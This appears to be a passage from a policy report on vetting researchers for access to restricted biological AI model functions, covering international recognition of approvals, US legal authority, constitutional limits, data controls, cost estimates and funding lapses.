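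The grounds for refusal could cause more trouble. Pryce might have been convicted of possessing cannabis as a student and only fined, though British law allows up to five years in prison. A British official might ignore the conviction, but a literal reading of the US select agent rules would bar him because the crime is punishable by more than a year in prison. Whether those rules cover foreign convictions isn't entirely clear, since the Supreme Court held in 2005 that similar words in a firearms law covered only convictions in American courts. The governments would have to agree on a common list of grounds or let each country keep a few extra grounds of its own.

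The scientific review should be easier to reuse across borders, because whether Pryce needs the model to study vaccine escape doesn't depend on which country he works in. But the American host would want to see who had reviewed his plan, and whether the reviewer had considered misuse as well as scientific merit. It would also need to know that "vaccine design" covered the same model functions in both countries, which a shared list of functions from UK AISI and CAISI would help establish.

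Expiry dates are simple by comparison, since an agreement could apply the shorter period of the two countries involved.

Withdrawals of approval are more urgent. If OpenAI reported suspicious questions from Pryce's account only to the American host, he might keep his British approval and move to another provider. Each host would need a contact who could act the same day, and the two would need a shared rule on whether a suspension in one country took effect in the other before an investigation. A short automatic suspension, followed by a review with a deadline, would be safer than waiting for two governments to agree, but a false alarm in one country could then interrupt research in both.

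Pryce would then need somewhere to appeal. A British tribunal could not order the FBI to reveal its evidence, and an American court might be slow and expensive for a university in Wales. The country whose information caused the refusal should hear the appeal, since its officials can correct the record. The British host could help Pryce file the appeal and restore his approval if he won.

Britain has agreements that could lead to such a system, though the known ones cover other subjects. The government has signed memorandums with the US and Japan on life sciences research and biological threats. The AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany on AI safety in June. Experts who compare model tests could extend that work to the functions that need vetting, but police and intelligence agencies would have to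 negotiate how to exchange records.

Recognition would not guarantee Pryce access to a model. In September 2026, anonymous sources told Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* goes further, describing the access as "blocked". British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, and by 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But UK AISI wrote in a letter that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it gave no organisation outside the US access. British approval would not have helped Pryce then, however thorough the vetting.

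An agreement would therefore have to cover access as well as checks. The US could promise that approved British researchers would get access to a restricted function on the same day as approved Americans, or within a fixed time, unless it gave Britain a specific security reason for the delay. The US may not want to make that promise. When asked about testers' access, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

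The two governments could begin with the easier checks. The American host could accept Britain's checks of Pryce's identity and job and read the British scientific review. It would run its own security search until the exchange of records worked. That would still save Pryce much of the paperwork. The governments would also need a clear rule for cases where Britain recognises an Australian approval. Without one, a scientist whom only Australia had checked could use a British approval to reach an American model.

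## What legal authority would an agency need?

How much new law an American agency would need depends mainly on what happens to an AI provider that ignores its decisions. If nothing happens, an agency could start with an executive order and its existing powers. If the provider loses a benefit, such as protection from lawsuits, Congress would probably have to create that benefit first. If serving an unvetted user is illegal, Congress would have to pass a licensing law, and courts would test that law against constitutional protections for free speech and due process.

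### A check that providers may use

In the lightest version, Duarte applies to an agency, which tells her whether she has passed. She shows the result to OpenAI, which can accept it, ignore it or ask for more.

An agency would need little new law to offer nonbinding advice, as long as the work fits a mission Congress has already given it. The Paperwork Reduction Act would still require White House approval before the agency asks ten or more people the same questions. The Privacy Act, which protects citizens and permanent residents, would require a public notice describing the files and generally forbid sharing them without consent, which an applicant could give on the form.

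FBI records are harder to get. The bureau's regulations allow it to share criminal records with a federal agency that a statute or an executive order authorises to receive them, so the president could probably give a vetting agency access by executive order. OpenAI could not get access that way, because a private company generally needs an act of Congress, such as the 1972 law that covers banks. Duarte can ask the FBI for a copy of her own criminal record and pass it on, but OpenAI would learn nothing from it about an open investigation.

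The select agent assessment also covers more than criminal records. The FBI can search further for that programme because a statute lists the grounds for barring someone, and no such statute exists for AI models. To give the host an equivalent check, Congress would have to authorise the FBI to run searches on people seeking access to biological AI, specify which databases it may use, and list the findings that count against an applicant. It should also allow the host to tell a provider whether the applicant passed, but nothing more.

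If the check is voluntary, applicants may have no way to challenge a negative opinion in court. Courts can usually review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences, and an opinion that OpenAI is free to ignore may have none. In Paul v. Davis (1976), a case about a police flyer that named a man as a shoplifter, the Supreme Court held that damage to someone's reputation alone does not trigger the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Duarte could still lose access everywhere if every provider followed the agency's opinions in practice.

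A voluntary check can acquire legal force even if Congress does nothing. Ropes & Gray points out that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care, which courts use to decide whether a company was negligent. State law can also give a check legal force. California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. A developer that breaks its own published framework also violates the law. If OpenAI promised in its framework to open certain functions only to people the host had approved, California could enforce that promise.

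### A benefit for providers that comply

The government could also let providers choose whether to use the host, but withhold benefits from those that don't. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that agencies could make federal contracts, grants, cloud credits and research partnerships depend on basic biosecurity requirements without a new statute.

The government's power to set terms for its contractors has limits. When the Biden administration required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts ruled against it in 2022 and 2023 because they did not think a law about efficient purchasing authorized the requirement. A contract requiring OpenAI to use the host's checks for government laboratories would be fairly safe from legal challenge, but one requiring it to use them for all its customers would be easier to challenge.

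Protecting AI providers from lawsuits would take an act of Congress. No federal statute specifically governs liability for AI models, so victims of an attack would have to sue under ordinary state law. They would need to show that the provider owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injuries. Congress could create a "safe harbour" for providers that follow the host's decisions. If OpenAI served only people with a valid approval, courts would presume that it had taken reasonable care. If it served someone without one, OpenAI would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

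California nearly adopted something similar in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. As Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the bill, a developer that had followed a written safety protocol in good faith would have had grounds to resist a claim, while one that had skipped the required tests would have started at a disadvantage.

A safe harbour influences a company only as much as the company fears being sued. Proving that a model's answer caused an outbreak could be very difficult, so OpenAI might decide that the protection wasn't worth the trouble. Providers would want it much more under a harsher liability rule. Some lawyers compare AI models to wild animals, whose owners must pay for the harm they do however careful the owners were. But in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's illegal use of their models.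 If Congress gave every developer that protection unconditionally, it would have little left to offer in return for vetting.

An existing law might provide a narrow version of the safe harbour. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can limit a seller's liability for products and services designed to prevent terrorism. A provider could argue that its vetting system qualifies, but the department would have to agree. The protection covers only claims arising from acts of terrorism.

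Any safe harbour should end when a provider ignores warning signs. Otherwise OpenAI, for example, could notice alarming questions from an approved account, do nothing, and cite the approval as a defence if someone sued.

Academic developers may need a different reward. Turner (2026), who has served on university promotion committees, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* that such committees have only recently begun to value open-source software, and that most would not yet give a scientist credit for releasing a tool under managed access.

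### A ban on serving unvetted users

No federal law requires an AI provider to check who is asking about biology. According to Fortune (2026), the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents for use as weapons, punishable by up to life in prison, and Congress expanded the law after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Prosecutors can use the law against someone who builds a weapon, but it does not require OpenAI to vet its users. The president's June order on AI disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

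An agency would probably fail if it claimed the power to license researchers under an older statute. Since Loper Bright (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a question of great economic or political importance. Requiring thousands of scientists to get a licence to use biological AI might well raise such a question.

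Congress could grant the power itself. A workable law would have to settle at least these points:

- which functions need an approval, and who updates the list
- whether it covers developers who publish their models' weights
- the grounds on which the host may refuse someone
- the host's access to FBI and intelligence records
- deadlines, written reasons and appeals
- penalties for providers and for applicants who lie
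- whether states may set stricter rules

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to require binding national standards for tiered access to biological AI tools. They would also let the federal AI testing center, then called CAISI, define which models the rules cover, review incidents and fine developers. The rules would cover even small models that have dangerous biological abilities or were trained on biological data. This matters for design tools, which may need far less computing power than a general model.

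For penalties, the same report suggests copying the Treasury's sanctions rules. Under those rules, a company that deals with a sanctioned person can owe a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. Such a rule would make OpenAI careful, but OpenAI might also turn away anyone whose name resembled one on a list. Congress could prevent many of these refusals by excusing a provider that had relied on a current approval from the host.

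A private organisation could do some of the vetting, but a government agency would have to stay in charge. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement, in which a private company helped run a telephone subsidy fund and the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions.

Once providers had to obey the host, its approvals would count as licences under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. If the host turned Duarte down, it would normally have to tell her promptly and briefly explain why. Before withdrawing an approval, it would usually have to warn her in writing and let her fix the problem. It could skip the warning if she had broken the rules wilfully or if public safety required it, so it could still suspend a suspicious account the same day.

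### Is a model's answer speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech and gives people some right to receive information. It does not apply to OpenAI's own decision to refuse Duarte access, because OpenAI is a private company. If a law required the refusal, a court would have to decide what the law restricts.

The government's best argument is that it is restricting the use of a tool. The law professor Peter Salib has argued that AI outputs are not protected speech, because no person means to say what the model produces. A program that designs a protein looks more like a laboratory instrument than a pamphlet. Duarte could still publish her work, read journals and talk to anyone she liked. If judges agreed that the law mainly regulated a commercial service, they would review it fairly leniently.

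The government has precedents to cite even if the answers count as speech. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban giving expert training to designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, although the check also burdens adults who may lawfully see the material.

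On the other side, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson have argued that a model's output can be protected speech because the company that shapes the model and the person who reads the answer have rights, even though the model has none. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. Duarte, like those addressees, would have to identify herself to the government before she could read something. The restriction would also depend on subject matter, since she could ask freely about astronomy but not about vaccine escape. Courts are usually hostile to such rules, and ask whether the government has a compelling interest and has restricted no more than it must.

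Preventing a pandemic is clearly a compelling interest, so the legal dispute would be over whether the restriction is narrowly tailored to it. The government would find the restriction much harder to defend if a free download or a library book gave nearly the same answer. The disputed estimates of how far restricted models are ahead of open ones would then become evidence in court.

Judges have barely begun to answer these questions. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and scholars still disagreed in August 2026, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

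The closest earlier legal dispute over dangerous technical information concerned encryption software in the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, sued for the right to publish his code. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court there ruled that source code was expression and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, partly because it set officials no firm deadlines and gave applicants no proper review in court. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final ruling followed. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the export rules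 were valid.

Bernstein's and Junger's cases would help a developer more than a user like Duarte, because they wanted to publish their own work and she wants a company's model to do something for her. If Congress required a licence to publish a model's weights, a university group that had built a model could argue that it was in Bernstein's position. However, people can't read weights the way they read source code, so a court might not treat the two alike.

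A vetting law with short deadlines and fast access to a judge would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that biological AI models' answers were speech. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and get a prompt ruling.

A voluntary system raises a different danger, that officials might use informal threats. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's insurance regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the claims were true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but may not use their power over one company to punish somebody else's speech.

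An agency could therefore tell OpenAI that Duarte had failed a neutral safety check. It could not hint that OpenAI's contracts were at risk in order to make the company cut her off for criticising the government's vaccine policy. If it did, she would have a strong claim even if the model's answers weren't speech, because her criticism is speech. Vullo doesn't settle whether officials may pressure a provider for a real safety reason unrelated to anyone's opinions.

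### Refusals that rest on secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". Duarte is Portuguese but lives in the United States, so she is entitled to this protection. It probably does not cover Pryce, who lives in Wales.

A researcher who challenged the host's procedure in court would first have to show that she had a legally protected interest in access. Her case would be stronger if the host had withdrawn an approval she was already using, or if the law required approval for everyone who met listed conditions. It would be weaker if she were applying for the first time and the law left the decision to an official's judgment. The court would then weigh how much the access mattered to her, how likely the procedure was to produce a mistake, and what a better procedure would cost the government.

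Ralls v. CFIUS (2014) is the most helpful precedent for her. Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used. Citing national security, President Obama ordered it to sell them. A federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls should first have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. By that standard, the host would owe Duarte an explanation such as "we have concerns about your work with this laboratory between 2019 and 2021", if it could give one without revealing a secret. She might then be able to show that she had left in 2018.

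The government would rely on Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. The Navy had given him its reasons and a chance to answer them, but he also wanted an independent board to decide whether the denial was justified. The Supreme Court ruled against him, saying that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting whether a person might betray a trust is up to the responsible agency.

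The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because Ralls was about a party's right to hear the evidence against it and Egan was about who makes the final judgment. Duarte's lawyer would say that a clearance gives someone access to the government's own secrets, while she wants to use a commercial product in her ordinary work. The government would reply that both decisions require predicting whether a person can be trusted with access. It would add that many people could die if the host is wrong about her, and that explaining its suspicion could expose an informant. This reply is strongest when the evidence comes from an intelligence source, and weak when the problem is an old arrest or a mix-up with someone else's name, which the host can describe safely.

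Congress can decide much of this in advance. The Court said in Egan that judges stay out of such matters unless Congress specifically provides otherwise, so a vetting law could direct them to review the substance of vetting decisions. Greene v. McElroy (1959) suggests that Congress should also explicitly authorise any use of secret evidence by the host. In that case, an aerospace engineer lost his clearance, and with it his career, because of statements from people he never got to question. The Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised such a procedure, and it did not decide what the Constitution required.

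In 2014 a judge in Oregon ruled that the appeals process for the no-fly list was inadequate. The government then began telling American citizens whether they were on the list and, where it could, giving them an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeals court upheld the new procedure in 2019 for the travellers who had sued. Vetting would probably meet the constitutional minimum if rejected researchers got a similar summary, a new reviewer and a judge who could read the full file. The select agent statute already provides for something close to this.

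### Controlling the data

Some proposals would create legal powers at an earlier stage, over the data that developers use to train biological models. The most detailed is a system of Biosecurity Data Levels, published in Science in February 2026. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the legal design. The system would cover only newly created data, and the great majority would stay open.

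| Level | Data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with monitoring |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts or avoid detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
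| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance |

Some early evidence supports the idea. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many forms of life, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. When researchers added sequences from human viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. But Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their ranking is partly guesswork. They assume that data on the effects of mutations are especially dangerous, but some models work with sequences alone.

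Duarte would face these rules as a producer of data. Her experiments on vaccine escape could easily fall under level 3 or 4. Before collecting the data, she would classify them with a tool the government provided, and a committee at her university or in her region would check her decision by a fixed deadline. At the upper levels, other scientists would bring their code to a secure computer and take away only results that had passed a check.

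Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and review the most worrying types of experiment. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The rules would bind private companies as well as government grantees, and scientists could appeal to a separate body. If Congress acted slowly, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could issue a first version of the rules for the researchers it funds.

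As Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the Science proposal, at the highest level the government would review outputs and strictly control models trained on the data. That could give officials a say in who uses those models. The board would not vet users of ordinary chatbots, and the controls would not affect a general model that had learned its virology from published papers.

The free speech problem could be worse here than with vetting. A refused user loses a model's help, but a scientist under these rules could not freely publish her own results, which is much closer to what Bernstein complained about. The main precedent is the law on nuclear weapons information. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that US law treats certain nuclear information as classified from the moment it exists, and that nothing similar covers biology. Courts have rarely tested even the nuclear rule. In 1979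 a judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. Rules that cover only new data of a few defined kinds would be easier to defend than a general secrecy law for virology.

### Other offices and boards

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a federal office that would set common standards for biological data, store the data and manage access to it. They also want NIH to develop a standard credential for trusted researchers, with a faster route for people at accredited institutions. Of all the proposals, this credential comes closest to a vetting service. NIH already decides who may see sensitive genetic data, and the credential could later help a provider decide who may use a model.

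Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call NIH's database of genetic and health information an excellent model of tiered access. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that NIH committees can take months to decide on a request, that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. An agency that copied NIH's tiers would need to set its own deadlines and create its own appeals process.

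The Harvard paper also suggests that the government host biological design tools on its own secure platform. This would avoid some of the legal difficulty, because an agency doesn't need power over private companies to decide who may log in to its own computers. It would still owe users constitutional protections, and developers would have to agree to put their tools there.

The Risky Research Review Act, from Senator Rand Paul and Representative Morgan Griffith, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to decide whether the government may fund high-risk experiments. The board would be independent of the agencies that award the grants, though that helps less if the president can dismiss its members. It would judge projects and could draw on both scientists and national security experts, which would be useful in a vetting host. But its power would come from controlling federal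 money, so it could not stop a privately funded laboratory or tell OpenAI which users it may serve.

Several other bills in the Harvard report's appendix touch on access:

- The Web of Biological Data Act would have the Department of Energy build a secure portal where American researchers could use biological datasets. Someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the same department test advanced models before release, including for help with biological weapons. It would test models and leave their users alone.
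- The Engineering Biology Readiness Act would make agencies look for gaps in biosecurity law and recommend changes, which could include a power to vet AI users.
- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, the bill on DNA orders, would also require a review of gaps in federal authority.

None of these had reached a committee markup by August 2026. OpenAI has endorsed the data portal and two bills on biological standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. None of the three would determine which customers OpenAI could serve.

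The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, is closer to a mandate. MeriTalk reports that it would require government review of powerful models and have the Commerce Department write binding regulations. Congress could add a duty to vet users to a bill like that more easily than it could create a new agency.

Any of these bills would need support from both parties. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues, and ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 votes. President Trump could also veto any bill that passes.

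## What would it cost, and what if funding or authority lapses?

Even a law that survived a veto would not by itself fund a vetting service, because Congress usually authorizes programs and funds them separately. An authorization gives an agency a task and often names a sum it may receive. An appropriation then lets the agency spend money, normally for one fiscal year, which starts in October. A vetting service would need both, and it could lose either.

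### What the candidates have now

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller funding gap, with UK AISI receiving almost six times as much as CAISI, and says it has more than three times the staff. The two ratios suggest a British budget of roughly $60 million to $80 million, and neither agency's budget pays for vetting people.

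ASPR is far larger. Congress gave it about $3.6 billion for fiscal 2024, roughly $2.8 billion of it for developing, buying and storing emergency medicines. Congress sets most of ASPR's money aside for particular purposes, so the agency could not simply move part of its vaccine budget to pay for reviewers.

The select agent programme is the only one of the four that spends much on checking people. The CDC, the Department of Agriculture and the FBI each pay for their own part of it, and the money covers laboratory inspections as well as checks on people, so it is hard to work out the cost of one approval.

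### Is it $20 million or $100 million?

Two proposals would authorize very different sums for the AI center. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would authorize $100 million for each of fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, and the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032.

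Obernolte called the lower sum "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the center needed.

If H.R. 9363 became law, the center would still have only the money Congress had appropriated. For fiscal 2026, lawmakers told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI and "up to" $10 million of it through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, so the center has no guaranteed minimum.

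NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes a plan to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, which is more than H.R. 9363 would authorize. But the same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

If Congress created a vetting service in December, the service might have to wait until spring for funding. The government is running on a stopgap law that holds spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes a list of exceptions that the White House has sent Congress for another stopgap, lasting until 31 March. Stopgap laws usually forbid agencies to start new activities, so the service might need an exception to start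 sooner.

### A rough estimate

A simple formula gives the yearly cost of a vetting service:

annual cost = (number of researchers ÷ years an approval lasts) × cost of one check + fixed costs

Existing schemes give some idea of what a check costs. The Transportation Security Administration charges port workers about $125 for a card that lasts five years. The fee covers a search of criminal, immigration and terrorism records. A full background investigation for a top secret clearance costs a federal agency roughly $5,500. Scientific review has no obvious price, so the estimate below has to guess it. It assumes:

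- **Length of approval:** three years, as in the select agent programme.
- **Record search:** $125, the port worker's fee.
- **Identity, affiliation and paperwork:** $75, a guess.
- **Scientific review:** $800, a guess based on eight hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour.
- **Fixed costs:** $10 million a year, also a guess. It allows $6 million for 30 permanent staff and $4 million for computer systems, appeals and following up providers' reports.

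For 10,000 researchers, the host would carry out about 3,333 checks a year. At $1,000 each, the checks would cost $3.3 million, and fixed costs would bring the total to $13.3 million.

| Type of check | Cost of one check | 10,000 researchers, per year | 100,000 researchers, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, affiliation and records | $200 | $10.7 million | $16.7 million |
| The same, plus scientific review | $1,000 | $13.3 million | $43.3 million |
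| Full clearance investigation, plus scientific review | $6,375 | $31.3 million | $222.5 million |

Even the cheapest service would cost more than CAISSI's $10 million budget. Checking 100,000 people with a scientific review would cost more than twice what H.R. 9363 would authorize for everything the center does, but less than half of the $100 million in the draft. The same service would use more than half of UK AISI's budget but slightly more than 1% of ASPR's.

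Full clearance investigations would be hard to justify for 100,000 people. Much of their cost comes from interviews and background checks, which would show little about whether a researcher needs a biological AI model for influenza work.

With 10,000 researchers, fixed costs make up three-quarters of the $13.3 million, so the number of permanent staff affects the total more than the price of each check does. With 100,000 researchers, the checks would cost more than the office, and the office would probably need to grow too.

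The host could save money by reviewing each research plan once instead of once per person. If five members of a laboratory shared a plan, the service for 100,000 researchers would cost about $22 million a year instead of $43.3 million. Annual renewals would raise the cost to $110 million.

The formula spreads applications evenly over three years, but everyone would need a check at once, so the first year could also cost $110 million. The host could phase in the checks, starting with the most dangerous functions.

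### What happened when chemical vetting lost its legal authority

Until 2023, high-risk chemical plants in the US had to meet federal security standards, known as CFATS. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran the programme. Plants could send CISA the names of people who had or wanted access to dangerous chemicals, and the agency checked them against the government's terrorist watch list.

The law behind the programme expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 that month to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. About 3,300 facilities no longer had to follow the programme's rules, according to the official notice quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023).

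Before the lapse, CISA checked an average of 9,000 names a month. Four months into it, CISA estimated that plants had decided on access for about 36,000 people without a check. After six months the figure was 54,000, according to Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*, and CISA had also missed more than 900 inspections. Over a third of its inspections normally found a security gap, so more than 300 plants probably had a gap that CISA had not found.

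The plants lost their only way to check people for terrorist ties. No one knows how many dangerous people got through, and the number could be zero. Over its whole life, the screening had identified more than 10 people with possible terrorist ties, which is very few for a program that checked 9,000 names a month.

They also lost the use of checks that CISA had already done. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* explains that CISA closed its enrolment portal and could no longer approve new credentials or validate existing ones. A guard could still look at a worker's card but couldn't find out whether it was still valid. If an AI vetting host lapsed in the same way, OpenAI would still have Duarte's approval on file but would have no way to learn of any problem the host had found.

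Restarting would take time even if Congress acted. In November 2024 the White House budget office refused to renew CISA's permission to collect the names. Chemical Facility Security News (2024) reported that the office said CISA should apply again after Congress had reauthorized the programme and the public had been able to comment. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Personnel Surety Program* still described the authority as expired in August 2025, and Congress does not appear to have restored it since.

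The section of H.R. 9363 that establishes the AI center would also expire, five years after enactment (three years in the June draft). If the bill became law this December, the center's legal basis would end in December 2031, although the bill authorizes money for it until September 2032.

If its legal authority lapsed, the center could probably continue under NIST's general powers, as it does today. A vetting service would be harder to sustain, because it would immediately lose its legal permission to use FBI records. Much of ASPR's preparedness law expired in 2023, but ASPR has fared better than a vetting service would because the statute that creates its leader's job has no end date.

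A vetting law could follow ASPR's example and put any end date only on the funding, so that the authority to vet people continues. It should also specify what happens to existing approvals if the host has to stop work. If Congress banned providers from serving unvetted users, and the ban stayed in force after the host stopped work, no new researcher could get access.

### What a shutdown does

An agency can keep its legal authority and still run out of money. Congress left most of the government unfunded from 1 October to 12 November 2025. During a shutdown, staff may generally work only if they are protecting life or property, or if another source funds their work.

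HHS planned to furlough about 41% of its staff, and the CDC about 64%, while ASPR kept its emergency operations running. NIST suspended much of its work. Most FBI staff stayed on the job without pay.

A vetting host could probably argue that suspending a suspicious account protects life. That argument would be harder to make for reading a new application from Duarte, unless she needed the model to respond to an outbreak. In the estimate for 100,000 researchers, a shutdown as long as the one in 2025 would leave about 3,900 applications waiting.

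If two departments split the work, a funding lapse at either one can stop it. A shorter shutdown in early 2026 affected only some departments. The package that ended it on 3 February included HHS's budget, according to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026). Congress had already funded the Commerce and Justice Departments in January. If the FBI had been checking records and HHS reviewing the science, the FBI could have finished its half of Duarte's application while the HHS reviewers were furloughed.

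Another shutdown may be close. With the 11 December deadline three weeks away, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) called one "a growing possibility".

### Would fees be steadier?

Fees can keep an agency open when Congress has not passed a budget, but only if the law lets the agency both collect and spend them. By default, federal agencies must hand fees to the Treasury, but Congress often makes exceptions. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft funding bill, would let the International Trade Administration keep $12 million in fees.

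Unlike H.R. 9363, the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would let the AI center charge large AI developers, and the organisations that audit them, enough to recover its costs. The fees would go into a separate account, and the center could spend them in any year without asking Congress again.

The rules for collecting and spending fees affect what work an agency can continue during a shutdown. Drug companies pay much of the cost of the FDA's reviews of their products, but the FDA needs approval from Congress each year to collect the fees. During the 2025 shutdown, it could use money left over from earlier years to continue existing reviews, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee.

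Fees would not have saved the chemical programme either, because CISA still had a budget when the authority expired.

Fee income also depends on demand. If a free model became as capable as the restricted ones, applications might fall by half while the host still had to pay its permanent staff. That could ruin a service with 10,000 researchers, where the office costs three times as much as the checks.

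A small service would also have to charge more. To cover the full cost of a check with scientific review, a host would need to charge about $4,000 per three-year approval if it served 10,000 researchers, or about $1,300 if it served 100,000. A laboratory of ten people would pay about $40,000 at the smaller host or $13,000 at the larger one.

Duarte could perhaps charge this to a grant. Teaching colleges, start-ups with no income, scientists working alone and many laboratories in poorer countries might give up on the restricted models. The DEA, which funds its registration system through fees, charges researchers about $300 a year and exempts government institutions. A vetting host could also grant exemptions, but someone else would then have to make up the lost revenue.

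Large developers could afford to pay for vetting. The June draft would charge only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a university group that had built a protein model would owe nothing. The companies might pass the cost on to their customers, but that would spread it over far more people than the biologists seeking access.

Like Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, the host would then depend on AI companies for much of its money. Congress could limit the problem by fixing each company's share in law, so that OpenAI, for example, could not withhold money after a refusal it disliked. The host should also charge for every application, whatever the outcome, because charging only for approvals would reward it for approving more of them. A voluntary service would have less protection, since a company that objected to its share could leave.

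Funding would probably be steadiest if Congress paid for the permanent office with money that stays available for several years, and large developers paid for the checks. A shutdown would then be less likely to close the service, and if applications fell, its costs would fall along with its income.

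## Should vetting be a condition of research funding?

The federal government funds a large share of American academic biology, so it can require many scientists to be vetted without regulating AI providers. A condition on Duarte's grant, for example, could forbid her to use a restricted biology model in the funded work until a vetting host has approved her.

### How a condition works

The funding agency writes a term into the grant, and the university agrees to it by taking the money. The university then has to make its staff comply. In Duarte's case, its grants office might ask for proof that she had been approved before paying for a model subscription. If she broke the rule, the agency could withhold payments, refuse to cover the cost, end the grant, or start proceedings to bar her or the university from new grants.

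Making vetting a condition of funding is attractive because agencies can already set many terms for their grants, and universities already have offices that enforce them. Their committees review biosafety, research on people and research on animals. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also certify that they run a research security programme, with training and rules on cybersecurity and foreign travel, according to UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies*.

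NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research, wants to expand this system. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) presents a draft biosafety policy that would cover biohazards in general, whereas the current rules cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. According to NIH's summary of the draft, each university would give a written assurance that it will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. An assurance for AI could similarly commit a university to name a responsible official, keep a current list of approved users and report misuse.

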